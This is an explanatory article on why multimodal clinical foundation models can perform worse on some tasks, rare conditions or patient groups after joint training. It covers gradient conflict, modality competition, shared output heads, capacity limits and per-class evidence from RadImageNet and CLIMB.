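# Negative transfer and hidden coupling in multimodal clinical foundation models

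## What do negative transfer and hidden coupling mean in a clinical model?

A multimodal clinical foundation model is a neural network that uses one set of learned weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to handle several types of medical data and several medical tasks. Each type of data, such as CT scans, electrocardiograms (ECGs), laboratory values or doctors' notes, is called a modality. Google's Med-PaLM M, for example, processes clinical text, images and genomic data with one set of weights (Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal, 2026, *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*).

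When a clinical model shares weights across uses, patterns learned from plentiful data can help where data are scarce. But uses that look separate to a doctor, such as reading an ankle MRI and reading a lung CT, then depend on the same weights. Negative transfer occurs when a model performs worse on one task, condition or patient group because developers added other data, modalities or tasks. Hidden coupling is a dependence between uses that isn't visible in the product's description or tests and that causes a change meant for one use to alter another.

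### From input to output

According to *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026), most models that predict a patient's course from hospital records give each modality its own encoder. An encoder is a network that turns raw data into lists of numbers, called features, for later layers to use. In *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs*, Liu, Placidi and colleagues (2026) built a model of this type to predict death in intensive care. The model takes in the patient's coded record (diagnoses, procedures, drugs, vital signs) as a sequence of events in time order. ECG traces, chest X-rays and clinical notes each pass through an encoder that other researchers had already trained and whose weights Liu and colleagues did not change. A small module then compresses each encoder's output, whatever its length, into eight vectors.

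A larger network reads the record and draws on those vectors. This network is the shared backbone, the part whose weights serve several modalities or tasks. Learned gates set how much each layer takes from the vectors, and a mask blocks any scan, trace or note that is not older than the event being processed, so the prediction cannot use information from the future. The network predicts one event after another until it has produced one possible future for the patient. Liu and colleagues sampled 20 futures per patient and used the share that contained a death as the predicted risk of death.

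Many models end instead in output heads, the last layers that turn the backbone's features into an answer for one task or one set of classes. *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging* (Kaiser, Braunmiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.35 million images in 165 classes, of which 34 belong to CT, 116 to MRI and 15 to ultrasound. A single shared head scores every CT image on all 165 classes, including the MRI and ultrasound classes that cannot apply to it, while separate heads score each image only on the classes of its own modality. Tasks can also share a module between the encoders and the heads. A model in *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026) has separate clinical encoders for four tasks (diagnosis, progression, a cognitive test score and brain atrophy) and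 sends their outputs through one module that combines them with the MRI scan.

"Multimodal" describes two different designs here. Liu and colleagues' model combines several inputs about one patient. The networks that Kaiser and colleagues tested take one image at a time and never combine a patient's CT with the same patient's ultrasound. Both designs share weights across modalities, but only the first lets a doctor add another input about the same patient.

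Fusion is the step where a model combines modalities. In early fusion, developers join the raw data or extracted features before a single model processes them. In late fusion, separate models each make a prediction, and a final step merges these, for instance by averaging. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, also describes intermediate fusion, where modalities interact inside the model, as they do in Liu and colleagues' design. *Multimodal fusion with deep neural networks*, a study of blood clots in the lung, tried a version called "joint fusion" with CT scans and patient records. In this version, training uses the error of the combined prediction to adjust each encoder.

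The stage at which modalities are fused largely determines how much one can disturb another. With late fusion, retraining the ECG model changes the combined prediction but not the CT model's weights. With joint fusion, a change in the ECG data can alter the CT encoder. Alfattni considers late fusion easier to audit because it is modular, though it misses finer interactions between modalities.

### Negative transfer, defined for a group

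Let g be a group, which may be a task, a condition or a subgroup of patients such as women over 70 or those scanned at one hospital. The effect of the added data on g is

Δ(g) = performance on g with the added data − performance on g without it

and negative transfer occurs when Δ(g) is below zero. Above zero, it is positive transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave a formal definition of this kind. They measured risk, meaning expected error, so their sign runs the other way and a positive gap is the bad result.

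Their definition requires the same training algorithm on both sides of the subtraction. They argue that comparing a joint model with the best conceivable model for g alone would mislead, because the difference could come entirely from the algorithm rather than the data. This matters for a common clinical comparison, between a joint model and a specialist model trained for one modality or task. A hospital choosing between the two has good reason to compare them as they are, but a deficit in the joint model does not by itself show that the added data caused it.

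*ForkMerge* (2023) calls negative transfer weak when developers might avoid it by changing the added task's weight in training, and strong when no weight helps. In its examples, which use pictures in different styles, paintings are the weak case and quick sketches are the strong one. If a medical device has strong negative transfer, its developers need to change the design or the data.

A low-prevalence class is a condition with few examples in a dataset, but it may be common in the population. Kaiser and colleagues note this about their own data, in which one prostate class had only 53 MRI training images although prostate disease is common. Applying evidence about low-prevalence classes to rare diseases therefore requires some caution.

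### How an average hides a loss

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 950 with the common form and 50 with a rare one. An old model detects 80% of the cases of each form. A new model, trained on more data, detects 84% of the common cases and 50% of the rare ones.

| Form of disease | Patients | Old model finds | New model finds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | 760 (80%) | 798 (84%) | +4 points |
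| Rare | 50 | 40 (80%) | 25 (50%) | −30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 823 (82.3%) | +2.3 points |

The overall share of patients found rises from 80% to 82.3%, even though the new model misses 15 more rare cases. If it missed every rare case, it would still find 798 of the 1,000 patients, only 0.2 percentage points below the old model's figure. With gains and losses of this size, the overall figure would still rise until the rare form made up almost 12% of all cases.

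The totals also don't show how many individual answers changed. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. From the table, at least 15 of the rare cases must be negative flips, but there could be as many as 25 among the rare cases and 152 among the common ones. Finding the true number requires comparing the two versions' answers for each patient.

The percentages in the example are sensitivities, and the studies in this field report several other measures as well:

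- Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model correctly flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.
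- F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of flagged patients who do have the condition), and it is zero when the model finds no true case.
- Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, so that about 10 in every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% should have the event.

A model can score well on some measures and fail on another. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a late-fusion model for predicting death in hospital as part of *CLIMB*, a benchmark of 4.51 million clinical samples. The model had an AUROC of 0.859 and a specificity of 0.983, but its sensitivity was 0.017, so it missed more than 98% of the deaths. They conclude that it had in effect defaulted to predicting survival. An AUROC that high suggests that the model's ranking of patients still contained useful information about risk and that the cut-off for raising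 an alarm was badly placed, but that ranking would not have helped a ward relying on the alarm.

The problem is worse for rare conditions. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives the example of screening for type 1 diabetes, which has a prevalence of about 0.55%, with a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%. At these rates, roughly nine in ten positive results would be false. The same review notes that two models with a similar AUROC can differ substantially in calibration. An update could therefore leave the AUROC unchanged while making every predicted risk in one group too high or too low.

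### Three comparisons that look alike

"The model got worse when we added X" can describe three different experiments, and each has its own baseline.

Negative transfer occurs when adding training data makes a model perform worse. To test for it, developers train two models in the same way, one with the extra data and one without, and compare them on the same patients with the same inputs. Dai and colleagues made this comparison for joint training on many tasks within a modality. On one ECG dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.474 for the single-task model to 0.704 for the joint one, which is a large positive transfer, but from a baseline no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues had warned that negative transfer is relative to this baseline, because added data can hardly worsen results for a group whose own data support only a weak model, but can worsen them for a group with ample data of its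 own.

Adding an input when the model is used is a separate matter from adding one during training. To measure its effect, the tester keeps the weights fixed and gives the model a chest X-ray alone, then the same X-ray with, for example, the patient's history. Alfattni distinguishes a radiology report that supervises pretraining from a clinical history that a doctor supplies with the scan. A model may benefit from reports in training even if it never receives one in practice. Alfattni adds that a fair test of an extra input must use the same patients, outcomes and data splits throughout, and must exclude inputs that give away the answer, such as the final report of the examination the model is meant to read.

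Published results often don't separate these two causes. Liu and colleagues' model reached an AUROC of 0.8651 for death in intensive care with the health record alone, and 0.8460 when it also had X-rays, ECGs and notes. The larger model differed both in its training and in the data it received at the time of use, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop of about 0.02. The drop is also small. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat all their experiments from different random starting points, and they advise against firm rankings of models with close scores.

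The remaining comparison is between a deployed version and its replacement. Patients experience this change directly, but the comparison is the least informative about causes because the new version may differ in data, architecture, image processing and alarm threshold all at once. The example of the 1,000 patients is a comparison of this kind. The loss on the rare form is real whatever caused it, but to call it negative transfer, the developers would have to retrain the new version without the added data and find that performance on the rare form recovered.

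### Hidden coupling

The idea is older than foundation models. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues' *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* drew on experience at Google to argue that machine learning mixes its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can improve one part in isolation. If the distribution of one input shifts, the weights on all the others may change too. They named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and extended it to training settings and data selection. They also described undeclared consumers, other systems that use a model's output. These create a "hidden tight coupling" because the people who change the model do not know which systems depend on it.

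A shared backbone brings this problem inside a single product, and freezing the weights of the parts that should stay the same may not contain it. In *SceneMiner* (2026), a study of a driving model, researchers upgraded the head that predicts how other road users will move. Its error fell almost tenfold, but two other heads, one that labels scenes and one that estimates risk, got much worse. The correlation used to measure the quality of the risk estimates even changed sign. The upgrade left the weights of those two heads unchanged but altered the signals that reached them through a shared module. The experiment used no clinical data, but an imaging model with several heads that feed one another has the same structure.

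Coupling can also stay hidden until a model is trained further. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training a language model to show one behaviour can make another emerge, and that this link may not show under most further training and may appear clearly only after a specific kind. Testing the model before that training would then miss the link.

In medicine, a coupling may link products made by different companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, notes in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for an advisory committee, that a product for spotting tumour tissue on a biopsy image could be built on the same foundation model as a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The maker of either product may have little control over that model and little knowledge of its training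 data. FDA warns that a change in those data could bias the device's performance.

Hidden coupling and negative transfer overlap but are not the same. A coupling may improve the other use or have no effect until the next update, and negative transfer can be present in a model's first release, before any update. Regulators have two main tools relevant to both. Change control determines which modifications a manufacturer may make to an authorised device, and what evidence or new review each one needs before it reaches patients. Post-market surveillance involves collecting and reviewing evidence on the device's safety and performance once it is on sale, to find harm that earlier testing missed.

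## Why can training on more data types or tasks make a model worse?

Researchers have proposed five ways in which sharing weights between modalities or tasks can make a model worse. The tasks may pull the weights in opposing directions, one modality may keep the model from learning another early in training, training may correct a shared output head on impossible answers, the network may be too small, or the tasks may need different amounts of training. Researchers have directly measured how tasks pull on the weights in models with billions of weights. They mostly infer the other four causes from how performance changes when they alter the design or the data.

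Rich Caruana's work in the 1990s popularised multi-task learning, the idea that a network can do better on new cases if it learns related tasks together. Later results were mixed. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) describes how researchers came to blame the failures on conflict between tasks during training and, from about 2018, designed training algorithms to reduce it. In 2022, two separate studies found that these algorithms did not consistently beat plain joint training.

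### Conflicting gradients

A loss is a number that measures a model's error on its training data. The gradient of a loss has one entry for each weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Suppose tasks A and B share weights and have gradients gA and gB. A joint step subtracts η(gA + gB) from the weights, where η is a small step size. For small steps, the change in a loss is approximately its gradient multiplied (as a dot product) by the change in the weights:

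change in loss A ≈ −η gA·(gA + gB) = −η(|gA|² + gA·gB)

The term |gA|² is the progress A makes from its own data, and gA·gB is the effect of B. B helps A when gA·gB is positive and slows A down when it is negative. If gA·gB falls below −|gA|², the step makes A worse.

If gA = (1, 0) and gB = (−3, 1), then |gA|² = 1, |gB|² = 10 and gA·gB = −3. Loss A rises by 2η, because its change is −η(1 − 3), and loss B falls by 7η, because its change is −η(10 − 3). The total loss falls by 5η, so a developer who watches only the total sees an improvement.

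Loss A rises only if gradient B points at least partly against gradient A and is also longer. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For loss A to rise, the cosine must be below −|gA|/|gB|. In the example, the cosine is about −0.95 and the threshold is about −0.32, so loss A rises. Two gradients of equal length can slow the fall in each other's loss, but to this approximation neither can make the other's loss rise.

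The proportions of data from A and B shift this threshold. Training usually averages the loss over examples, so if A supplies a share p of the data, the change in A's loss becomes −η(p|gA|² + (1 − p)gA·gB). When the gradients are equally long and A supplies half the data, B cannot raise A's loss. When A supplies only 3%, its loss rises if the gradients oppose each other even slightly, with a cosine below about −0.03.

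Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, prove a related result for data with a majority and a minority group. Under their assumptions, almost anywhere in the space of possible weights, a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss. Training can therefore stall near a solution that ignores the minority. They tested this on an image task in which the minority made up about 3% of the data. The weights of the solution that ignored the minority differed by only 0.6% from those of the full-data solution, but getting from the first to the second took an average of 469 more passes through the data. They also describe an effect studied in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022), where the share of minority cases that a network detects falls at the start of training because the majority's gradients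 dominate.

The training algorithm affects how strongly plentiful data dominate. In a simple model from *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024), a class that is 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to reach the same loss under plain gradient descent. An algorithm that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, a simplified version of the widely used Adam algorithm, removes this dependence on frequency. The derivation above may therefore overstate the disadvantage of rare classes in models trained with Adam.

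If conflict causes negative transfer, it should show up in the gradients of large models. *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradients from text with those from image–text pairs in each layer of a fully shared transformer, the standard architecture for language models. As a baseline, it compared the gradients from two random halves of the mixed data. The text and image–text gradients agreed less than the baseline, especially in the first and last layers. But gradients can agree less than the baseline without pointing in opposite directions.

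Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro on pairs of better and worse outputs. The model both answers questions about images and generates images, and the gradients for these two tasks were almost exactly at right angles. The image-generation gradients were 11 to 14 times as long, mainly because an image takes 576 tokens (the units the model processes) and an answer only about 30 to 100. Gradients at right angles do each other no harm at a fixed step size, but many training algorithms cap or rescale the whole step, and the shorter gradient then contributes little to it, about 7% here.

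Rao and Rachuri consider this imbalance the main cause of interference, but their attempt to correct it only weakly supports that view. Training on questions alone raised the question-answering score by 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 6, and joint training erased the gain. Balancing the gradients recovered only 0.01 to 0.04, which was not statistically significant.

An average over a whole network can also hide local conflict between gradients. *Beyond Layers* (2026) breaks down the gradient for image generation by layer and by position in the image. The strongest conflict had a cosine similarity of −0.37 in the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and −0.42 in a smaller model, Show-o. At −0.37, one gradient would have to be about 2.7 times as long as the other for their sum to raise the loss of the shorter one.

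Gradient conflict may not predict worse final results. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* They trained 63 very small networks, of 3.2 to 6.7 million parameters, to answer questions about coloured grids and generate such grids, varying the data mix, random start and method of combining gradients. No network-wide measure of how much the gradients opposed each other, taken a quarter of the way through training, reliably predicted the final score. In one set of runs, the network failed completely at generating grids, although its conflict measures were no worse than those of successful runs.

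When Jiang and colleagues removed the conflict altogether, the score changed by only 0.002, far less than it varied between random starts. But the conflict was small to begin with, averaging 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the experiment provides little evidence about models with strong conflict.

Mueller and colleagues had found a similar gap on standard image and text benchmarks, where more conflict went with poorer progress on the training data but had little or no correlation with performance on new data. This is a basic limit of the derivation, which describes training loss, not accuracy on new patients. A low conflict reading therefore can't replace testing on each task and patient group.

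These measurements may also not carry over to medicine, because most of the large models in question generate images, while most clinical models only interpret them. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) ran 268 experiments on mixtures of text, images and audio, with models of 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the losses. In the formula, a positive coefficient means that data from one modality work like extra data for another, and a negative one means that they interfere. Text had a coefficient of −0.583 for images overall. Fitting the two image tasks separately gave −0.716 for generating images but +0.400 for understanding them.

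### Modality competition

In 2020, Weiyao Wang, Du Tran and Matt Feiszli reported that the best single-modality network could outperform one trained jointly on all the modalities, even though the joint network had more information. In *Modality Competition* (2022), Huang, Lin and colleagues offered a proof of how this can happen.

They assume K equally common classes and two modalities that describe the same case, such as a scan and a blood test. In each modality, every class has its own pattern. An input contains the pattern of the true class, a few patterns from other classes, and noise. The true pattern is usually strong. With a small probability, μ1 in modality 1 and μ2 in modality 2, it is so faint that the other patterns outweigh it, and the class cannot be identified from that modality alone. Each modality has an encoder with one layer of neurons, and the network adds the two encoders'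 outputs to get a score for each class. Plain gradient descent trains both encoders from small random weights.

For large K and long enough training, Huang and colleagues prove that the following holds with high probability:

- A network trained on one modality makes no errors on its training data. On new cases its error rate is about μ1 or μ2, because it fails only where the pattern is faint.
- A jointly trained network also makes no errors on its training data, but one of its encoders may learn poorly. With probability p1 this is the encoder for modality 2, and with probability p2 it is the encoder for modality 1. That encoder, used alone, gets at least 1 in K new cases wrong. The two probabilities add up to almost 1, and neither is negligible.
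- The joint network's error on new cases is about p1μ1 + p2μ2, which cannot be lower than the smaller of μ1 and μ2.

Suppose, for illustration, that the error is 5% with modality 1 alone and 20% with modality 2 alone, and that p1 is 0.7. The joint network's error is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%, almost twice the error with modality 1 alone. A network that made full use of both modalities would fail only when both patterns were faint, which would happen in about 1% of cases if the two were independent.

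The bound of 1 in K is weaker than Huang and colleagues suggest. They liken it to random guessing, but a random guess among K classes is wrong far more often, in all but 1 in K cases. An encoder that fails completely on one class and gets the rest right has an error of 1 in K.

The proof depends on the start of training. For a given class, let Γ be the best match between any neuron in an encoder and the class's pattern. While Γ is small, each training step increases it by an amount roughly proportional to Γ^(q−1), where q is at least 3, so an encoder that starts slightly ahead widens its lead. With q = 3 and the modalities otherwise equal, by the time an encoder that starts at 0.011 reaches 1, one that starts at 0.010 has reached only about 0.1. The network can then classify most training cases with the leading encoder alone, and the small remaining loss provides little gradient to train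 the other. The random starting weights therefore help determine which modality the network learns for each class, although a modality with a stronger signal is more likely to be learned.

Today's models are far from this setting. They have deep encoders, often pretrained, and many combine modalities in their inner layers instead of adding scores at the end. The key step in the proof assumes random starting weights, so it doesn't apply directly to pretrained models. Joint training also cannot impair encoders that stay frozen, as in Liu and colleagues' intensive-care model. The theorem requires two inputs about the same case, so it does not cover single-image networks such as those of Kaiser and colleagues.

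Later work nevertheless suggests that a network's state at the start of joint training affects how modalities compete. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) extends the theory to two-stage training and finds that the first stage can amplify the competition, leave it in place, reverse it or end it. However, its measure of a modality's competitive strength is impractical to compute for real deep networks. In experiments with transformers, *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that the modality trained first tends to dominate, but that training both from the start can reverse this, depending on token order.

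*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), by researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, provides evidence from larger models. The researchers trained models of 2.3 billion parameters on up to 800 billion tokens of text before adding any images. After longer text-only phases, the layers reserved for images were less active, image tokens received a smaller share of attention, and scores on most visual tasks were lower. These experiments directly measure the neglect of a modality, but they test the effect of training order, not the random initialization in Huang and colleagues' theorem.

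### Shared output heads

A classifier usually turns its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of class c = e^(score of c) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. Its gradient with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one. Each training image therefore raises the true class's score and lowers every other class's score in proportion to that class's probability.

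In Kaiser and colleagues' data, a CT image cannot belong to 131 of the 165 classes. If all classes start with equal probability, those 131 receive about 80% of the downward correction. These corrections pass back through the shared layers and train the network to tell CT from MRI and ultrasound, even though each image's type is already in its records.

A shared head may also especially hurt classes with few images. Every CT and ultrasound image used in training lowers the scores of all the MRI classes. A common MRI class has thousands of its own images to raise its score again, but one class of foot injury in these data had only 37. With separate heads, CT and ultrasound images no longer lower the scores of MRI classes, though images from other MRI classes still do.

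The effect should weaken during training, because the corrections shrink as the probabilities of the impossible classes approach zero. Telling the modalities apart is easy, and Kaiser and colleagues did it with over 99.9% accuracy using a network of about 61,000 parameters. Under this mechanism, harm should therefore occur mainly early in training, or in classes with too few images for the model to recover.

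Kaiser and colleagues tested the prediction by replacing the shared head with one head per modality. The average F1 across MRI classes rose from 0.409 to 0.454, with the gain concentrated in low-prevalence classes. They did not measure the gradients, and they call interference between gradients only a likely cause. Using separate heads also increased the total number of parameters from 30.8 million to 35.0 million, which could explain part of the gain, although both versions used about the same number for any one image.

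### Limited capacity

A network with a fixed number of weights can represent only so much. If this limit causes the harm, the harm should shrink as the model grows and be greater when the added data are harder to learn. Earlier work by Aghajanyan and colleagues, as described in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), fits the first prediction. It identified a "competition barrier", a combination of model size and data volume beyond which modalities help each other more than they interfere.

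The formula from Khandelwal and colleagues puts a number on the loss of capacity. If a modality supplies a share h of the training data, a model with N parameters performs on it as if it had

effective parameters = N × e^(c(1 − h))

where c is a fitted number for each modality. The values were −0.46 for text, −0.85 for images and −1.87 for audio. For a modality that supplies 10% of the data, the effective number of parameters is 66% of the total for text, 47% for images and only 19% for audio.

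Khandelwal and colleagues tested the formula on three new training runs, including one with a model of 12.6 billion parameters, and eight of its nine predictions were within 2.6% of the observed loss. But they inferred the effective parameters from loss curves rather than counting the weights that each modality uses. They also warn that the values depend on choices such as how the model divides data into tokens. We therefore shouldn't expect the figure for audio to hold for ECGs.

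*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* provides evidence both for and against the capacity explanation. In a model with some separate layers for each modality, adding images of plain colours reduced perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 0.211 compared with training on text alone. Adding real photographs increased it by 0.075. This fits the prediction that harder data do more harm.

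When text and images shared all the layers, however, perplexity rose by 0.272, even though the added images were plain colours. Such images should need hardly any capacity, so interference within the shared layers seems a better explanation than a lack of capacity. Giving each modality its own feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, turned this loss into the gain of 0.211. This change also added parameters, and all the experiments used a single random seed, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

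Medical studies also have trouble separating the two causes. In *Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026), adding parts specific to each modality improved 15 of 18 benchmark results, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from routing images to those parts and how much from the extra parameters. Kaiser and colleagues did test a single network with as many parameters as their combined design. It still missed the rare classes that the combined design recovered, so size alone was evidently not enough to recover them.

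### Unequal learning speeds

Even when a network is large enough to handle all its modalities, they may need different amounts of training. *MILES* (2025) lists differences in learning speed, convergence and generalisation among the proposed reasons why joint networks neglect some modalities. Developers normally stop training a joint network at one point for all its uses. If they choose that point by average performance, the network may already be memorising the training cases of one modality while it is still learning another.

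Repeating a small dataset to balance it against a large one helps less with each pass. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass through the same image data is worth 63% as much as new data, a third pass 23%, and a fifth pass only 3%. They caution that their type of network, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, may memorise data faster than others.

Networks may be slowest to learn signals that depend on two modalities together. In one of Ma and Narayanan's experiments, a network received images and recordings of digits. Some tasks required only one modality, but one required both, because the network had to give the last digit of the sum of a written and a spoken digit. The network soon learned the single-modality tasks but stayed at chance on the sum until the training data held roughly 2,900 different pairs. Adding unpaired images or recordings never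 improved its performance on the sum. When all the pairs came at the start of training, the network learned the sum and then forgot it while training on unpaired data. A clinical model could fail in the same way on a diagnosis that requires an ECG and an X-ray together, if few patients in its training data have both.

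## Does joint training help or harm rare conditions and patient subgroups?

Joint training tends to help where a task or condition has little data of its own, but it often slightly reduces performance where a specialist model was already good. Features learned from several modalities seem to help low-prevalence classes, while an output head shared between modalities seems to hurt them. Very few studies have measured whether adding a modality or task makes results worse for patient subgroups, such as Black patients or people over 80. Most studies instead measure the performance gap between groups, which can shrink even as results get worse for one group.

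### Low-prevalence classes in RadImageNet

The most detailed evidence on low-prevalence classes comes from Kaiser and colleagues, who used RadImageNet, a public collection of CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They compared three kinds of network:

- In a dense network, every weight takes part in reading every image. They trained three sizes, with 7.1, 26.8 and 35.0 million parameters.
- In a routed network, a small router identifies the image's modality and sends it to one of three experts, which are sub-networks for CT, MRI and ultrasound.
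- The combined network has the same router and experts, plus a generalist, a sub-network that reads every image. It joins the generalist's features to the expert's before the output head.

Kaiser and colleagues first trained a generalist on all 165 classes, then copied it to make the experts and trained each one further on its own modality. The routed network therefore starts with what the generalist learned from all three modalities, and the experiment tests whether it retains this after each expert trains on one modality alone. When they skipped the copying, the routed network's score fell from 0.764 to 0.639 on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), an overall measure on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Early joint training evidently helped a great deal, though a drop this large may partly reflect trouble in training the experts.

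Routing by modality raised the overall MCC from 0.752 (for the middle-sized dense network) to 0.764 but made MRI results worse. F1 rose by 0.041 for lung CT and by 0.008 for ultrasound, but it fell in all eight groups of MRI classes, by as much as 0.087 for the brain. It dropped to zero for three MRI classes: a class of pituitary disease (from 0.727); coalition, which is an abnormal joining of bones in the foot (from 0.400); and injury to the spring ligament, which supports the arch of the foot (from 0.316).

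Kaiser and colleagues also trained a network that learned its own routing. One of its three experts specialised in lung CT, and the other two handled a mixture. This network beat the middle-sized dense network in all 11 anatomical groups, with the largest gain in ankle MRI (0.083). It still failed on the low-prevalence classes, so even averages by body part can hide such failures.

The combined network had the best MCC, 0.770. It also detected six classes, each with fewer than 100 images, on which every other network reportedly had an F1 of zero. Two standard remedies for rare classes, giving hard examples more weight during training and rebalancing the classifier afterwards, had not enabled the largest dense network to detect them.

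Sharing the output head had the opposite effect from sharing features. Switching to separate heads raised the average F1 across MRI classes by 0.045, but raised the overall MCC only from 0.762 to 0.765.

These results are weakest for the rarest classes. The table compares the combined network with the best of the other networks on each class. The ± figures are standard deviations over nine training runs.

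| Class | Training images | Test images | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisfranc (midfoot) injury, MRI | 37 | 8 | +0.60 ± 0.12 |
| Spring ligament injury, MRI | 83 | 5 | +0.56 ± 0.20 |
| Coalition, MRI | 50 | 4 | +0.56 ± 0.36 |
| Haematoma of the ankle or foot, MRI | 165 | 29 | +0.55 ± 0.04 |
| Extensor disorder of the ankle or foot, MRI | 536 | 83 | +0.44 ± 0.03 |
| Tumour of the ankle or foot, MRI | 745 | 95 | +0.33 ± 0.02 |
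| Kidney lesion, MRI | 1,627 | 234 | −0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Normal abdomen, CT | 57,432 | 6,689 | −0.11 ± 0.03 |

Coalition has four test images. A network that detects one of them with no false positives has an F1 of 0.4, so the routed network's fall from 0.400 to zero could come from missing one more image. The standard deviations don't reflect this uncertainty, because they measure variation between random starts on the same test images, not between patients.

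The paper's reported results are also inconsistent. The text gives the middle-sized dense network an F1 of 0.400 on coalition and 0.316 on spring ligament injury, but the per-class results table marks both as classes on which every baseline scored zero. If the text is right, the combined network's gains on these two classes are about 0.16 and 0.24, not 0.56, and at most four classes are newly detectable, not the six claimed.

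The gains on haematoma, extensor disorders and tumours are more convincing, because they were measured on 29 to 95 test images and vary little between runs. These classes had 165 to 745 training images, few for a dataset of this size but far more than the rarest classes had. The largest loss was on normal abdominal CT, where a small fall in performance affects many more scans than a gain on coalition does. The comparison is demanding, though, because it sets one network against whichever competitor did best on each class.

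Kaiser and colleagues attribute the gains on rare classes to information from other modalities. The comparison between the combined and routed networks supports this, since they differ only in the generalist, but the generalist also doubles the number of features that reach the output head. The paper lacks a control that trains the second sub-network on MRI alone to test whether the CT and ultrasound images matter. Size alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because the equally large dense network failed.

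The designs ranked in the same order when Kaiser and colleagues replaced the convolutional networks with small transformers. The better dense transformer had an MCC of 0.737, the routed one 0.741 and the combined one 0.745. They report that performance on the rare classes recovered with transformers too.

### Gains and losses across clinical datasets

RadImageNet covers classes within one collection, while CLIMB, by Dai and colleagues, combines 44 public datasets. They trained one image encoder on all the imaging tasks, from chest X-rays to photographs of skin, and compared it with encoders of the same type, each trained on a single dataset. They conclude that joint training improves performance substantially and consistently, especially in understudied areas.

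Their detailed results are more mixed. Across the 23 imaging datasets with an AUROC for both versions, joint training raised it on 12, by an average of 0.109, and lowered it on 11, by an average of 0.019. The average over all 23 rose by about 0.05. The table gives the largest falls and some of the largest rises.

| Dataset | Single-dataset AUROC | Joint AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-US (lung ultrasound) | 0.500 | 0.825 | +0.325 |
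| COVID-BLUES (lung ultrasound) | 0.528 | 0.732 | +0.204 |
| BUSI (breast ultrasound) | 0.637 | 0.765 | +0.128 |
| Brain Tumor (type of tumour on MRI) | 0.829 | 0.929 | +0.100 |
| RSPECT (lung clots on CT) | 0.968 | 0.940 | −0.028 |
| BCSS (tissue types on pathology slides) | 0.843 | 0.810 | −0.033 |
| ISIC 2020 (skin cancer) | 0.894 | 0.853 | −0.041 |
| JICHI (diabetic eye disease) | 0.899 | 0.857 | −0.043 |

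The datasets that gained from joint training had an average AUROC of 0.70 beforehand, compared with 0.85 for those that lost. This fits Wang and colleagues' point that added data can hardly harm a task whose own data support only a weak model. But part of the pattern may be an artefact, because almost any second attempt will look like an improvement if the single-dataset model did badly by chance. On COVID-US, the single-dataset encoder had learned nothing, with an AUROC of exactly 0.500. Dai and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these comparisons, and many of the smaller differences could be noise.

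ISIC 2020 is the closest case to a rare condition, because malignant lesions make up under 2% of its test images. Joint training lowered the AUROC, and the effect on decisions was probably much larger. The single-dataset encoder found about half of the malignant lesions. For the joint encoder, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.504, which suggests that they are averages over the two classes. Together with an accuracy of 98.2%, they imply that the joint encoder called nearly every lesion benign and found only about 1% of the malignant ones. A different decision threshold could recover many of the malignant lesions it missed, since it still ranked lesions fairly well. Training may also have weighted the rare class differently for the two encoders, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the added data.

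The evidence for positive transfer is more consistent for ECGs. Dai and colleagues tested two types of network on four ECG datasets, and joint training raised the AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.23. But the single-dataset baselines look weak. On PTB-XL, one of the four datasets, their baseline reached an AUROC of only 0.776, while they cite a published result of 0.896 for the same type of network. Well-tuned baselines would have left less room for improvement.

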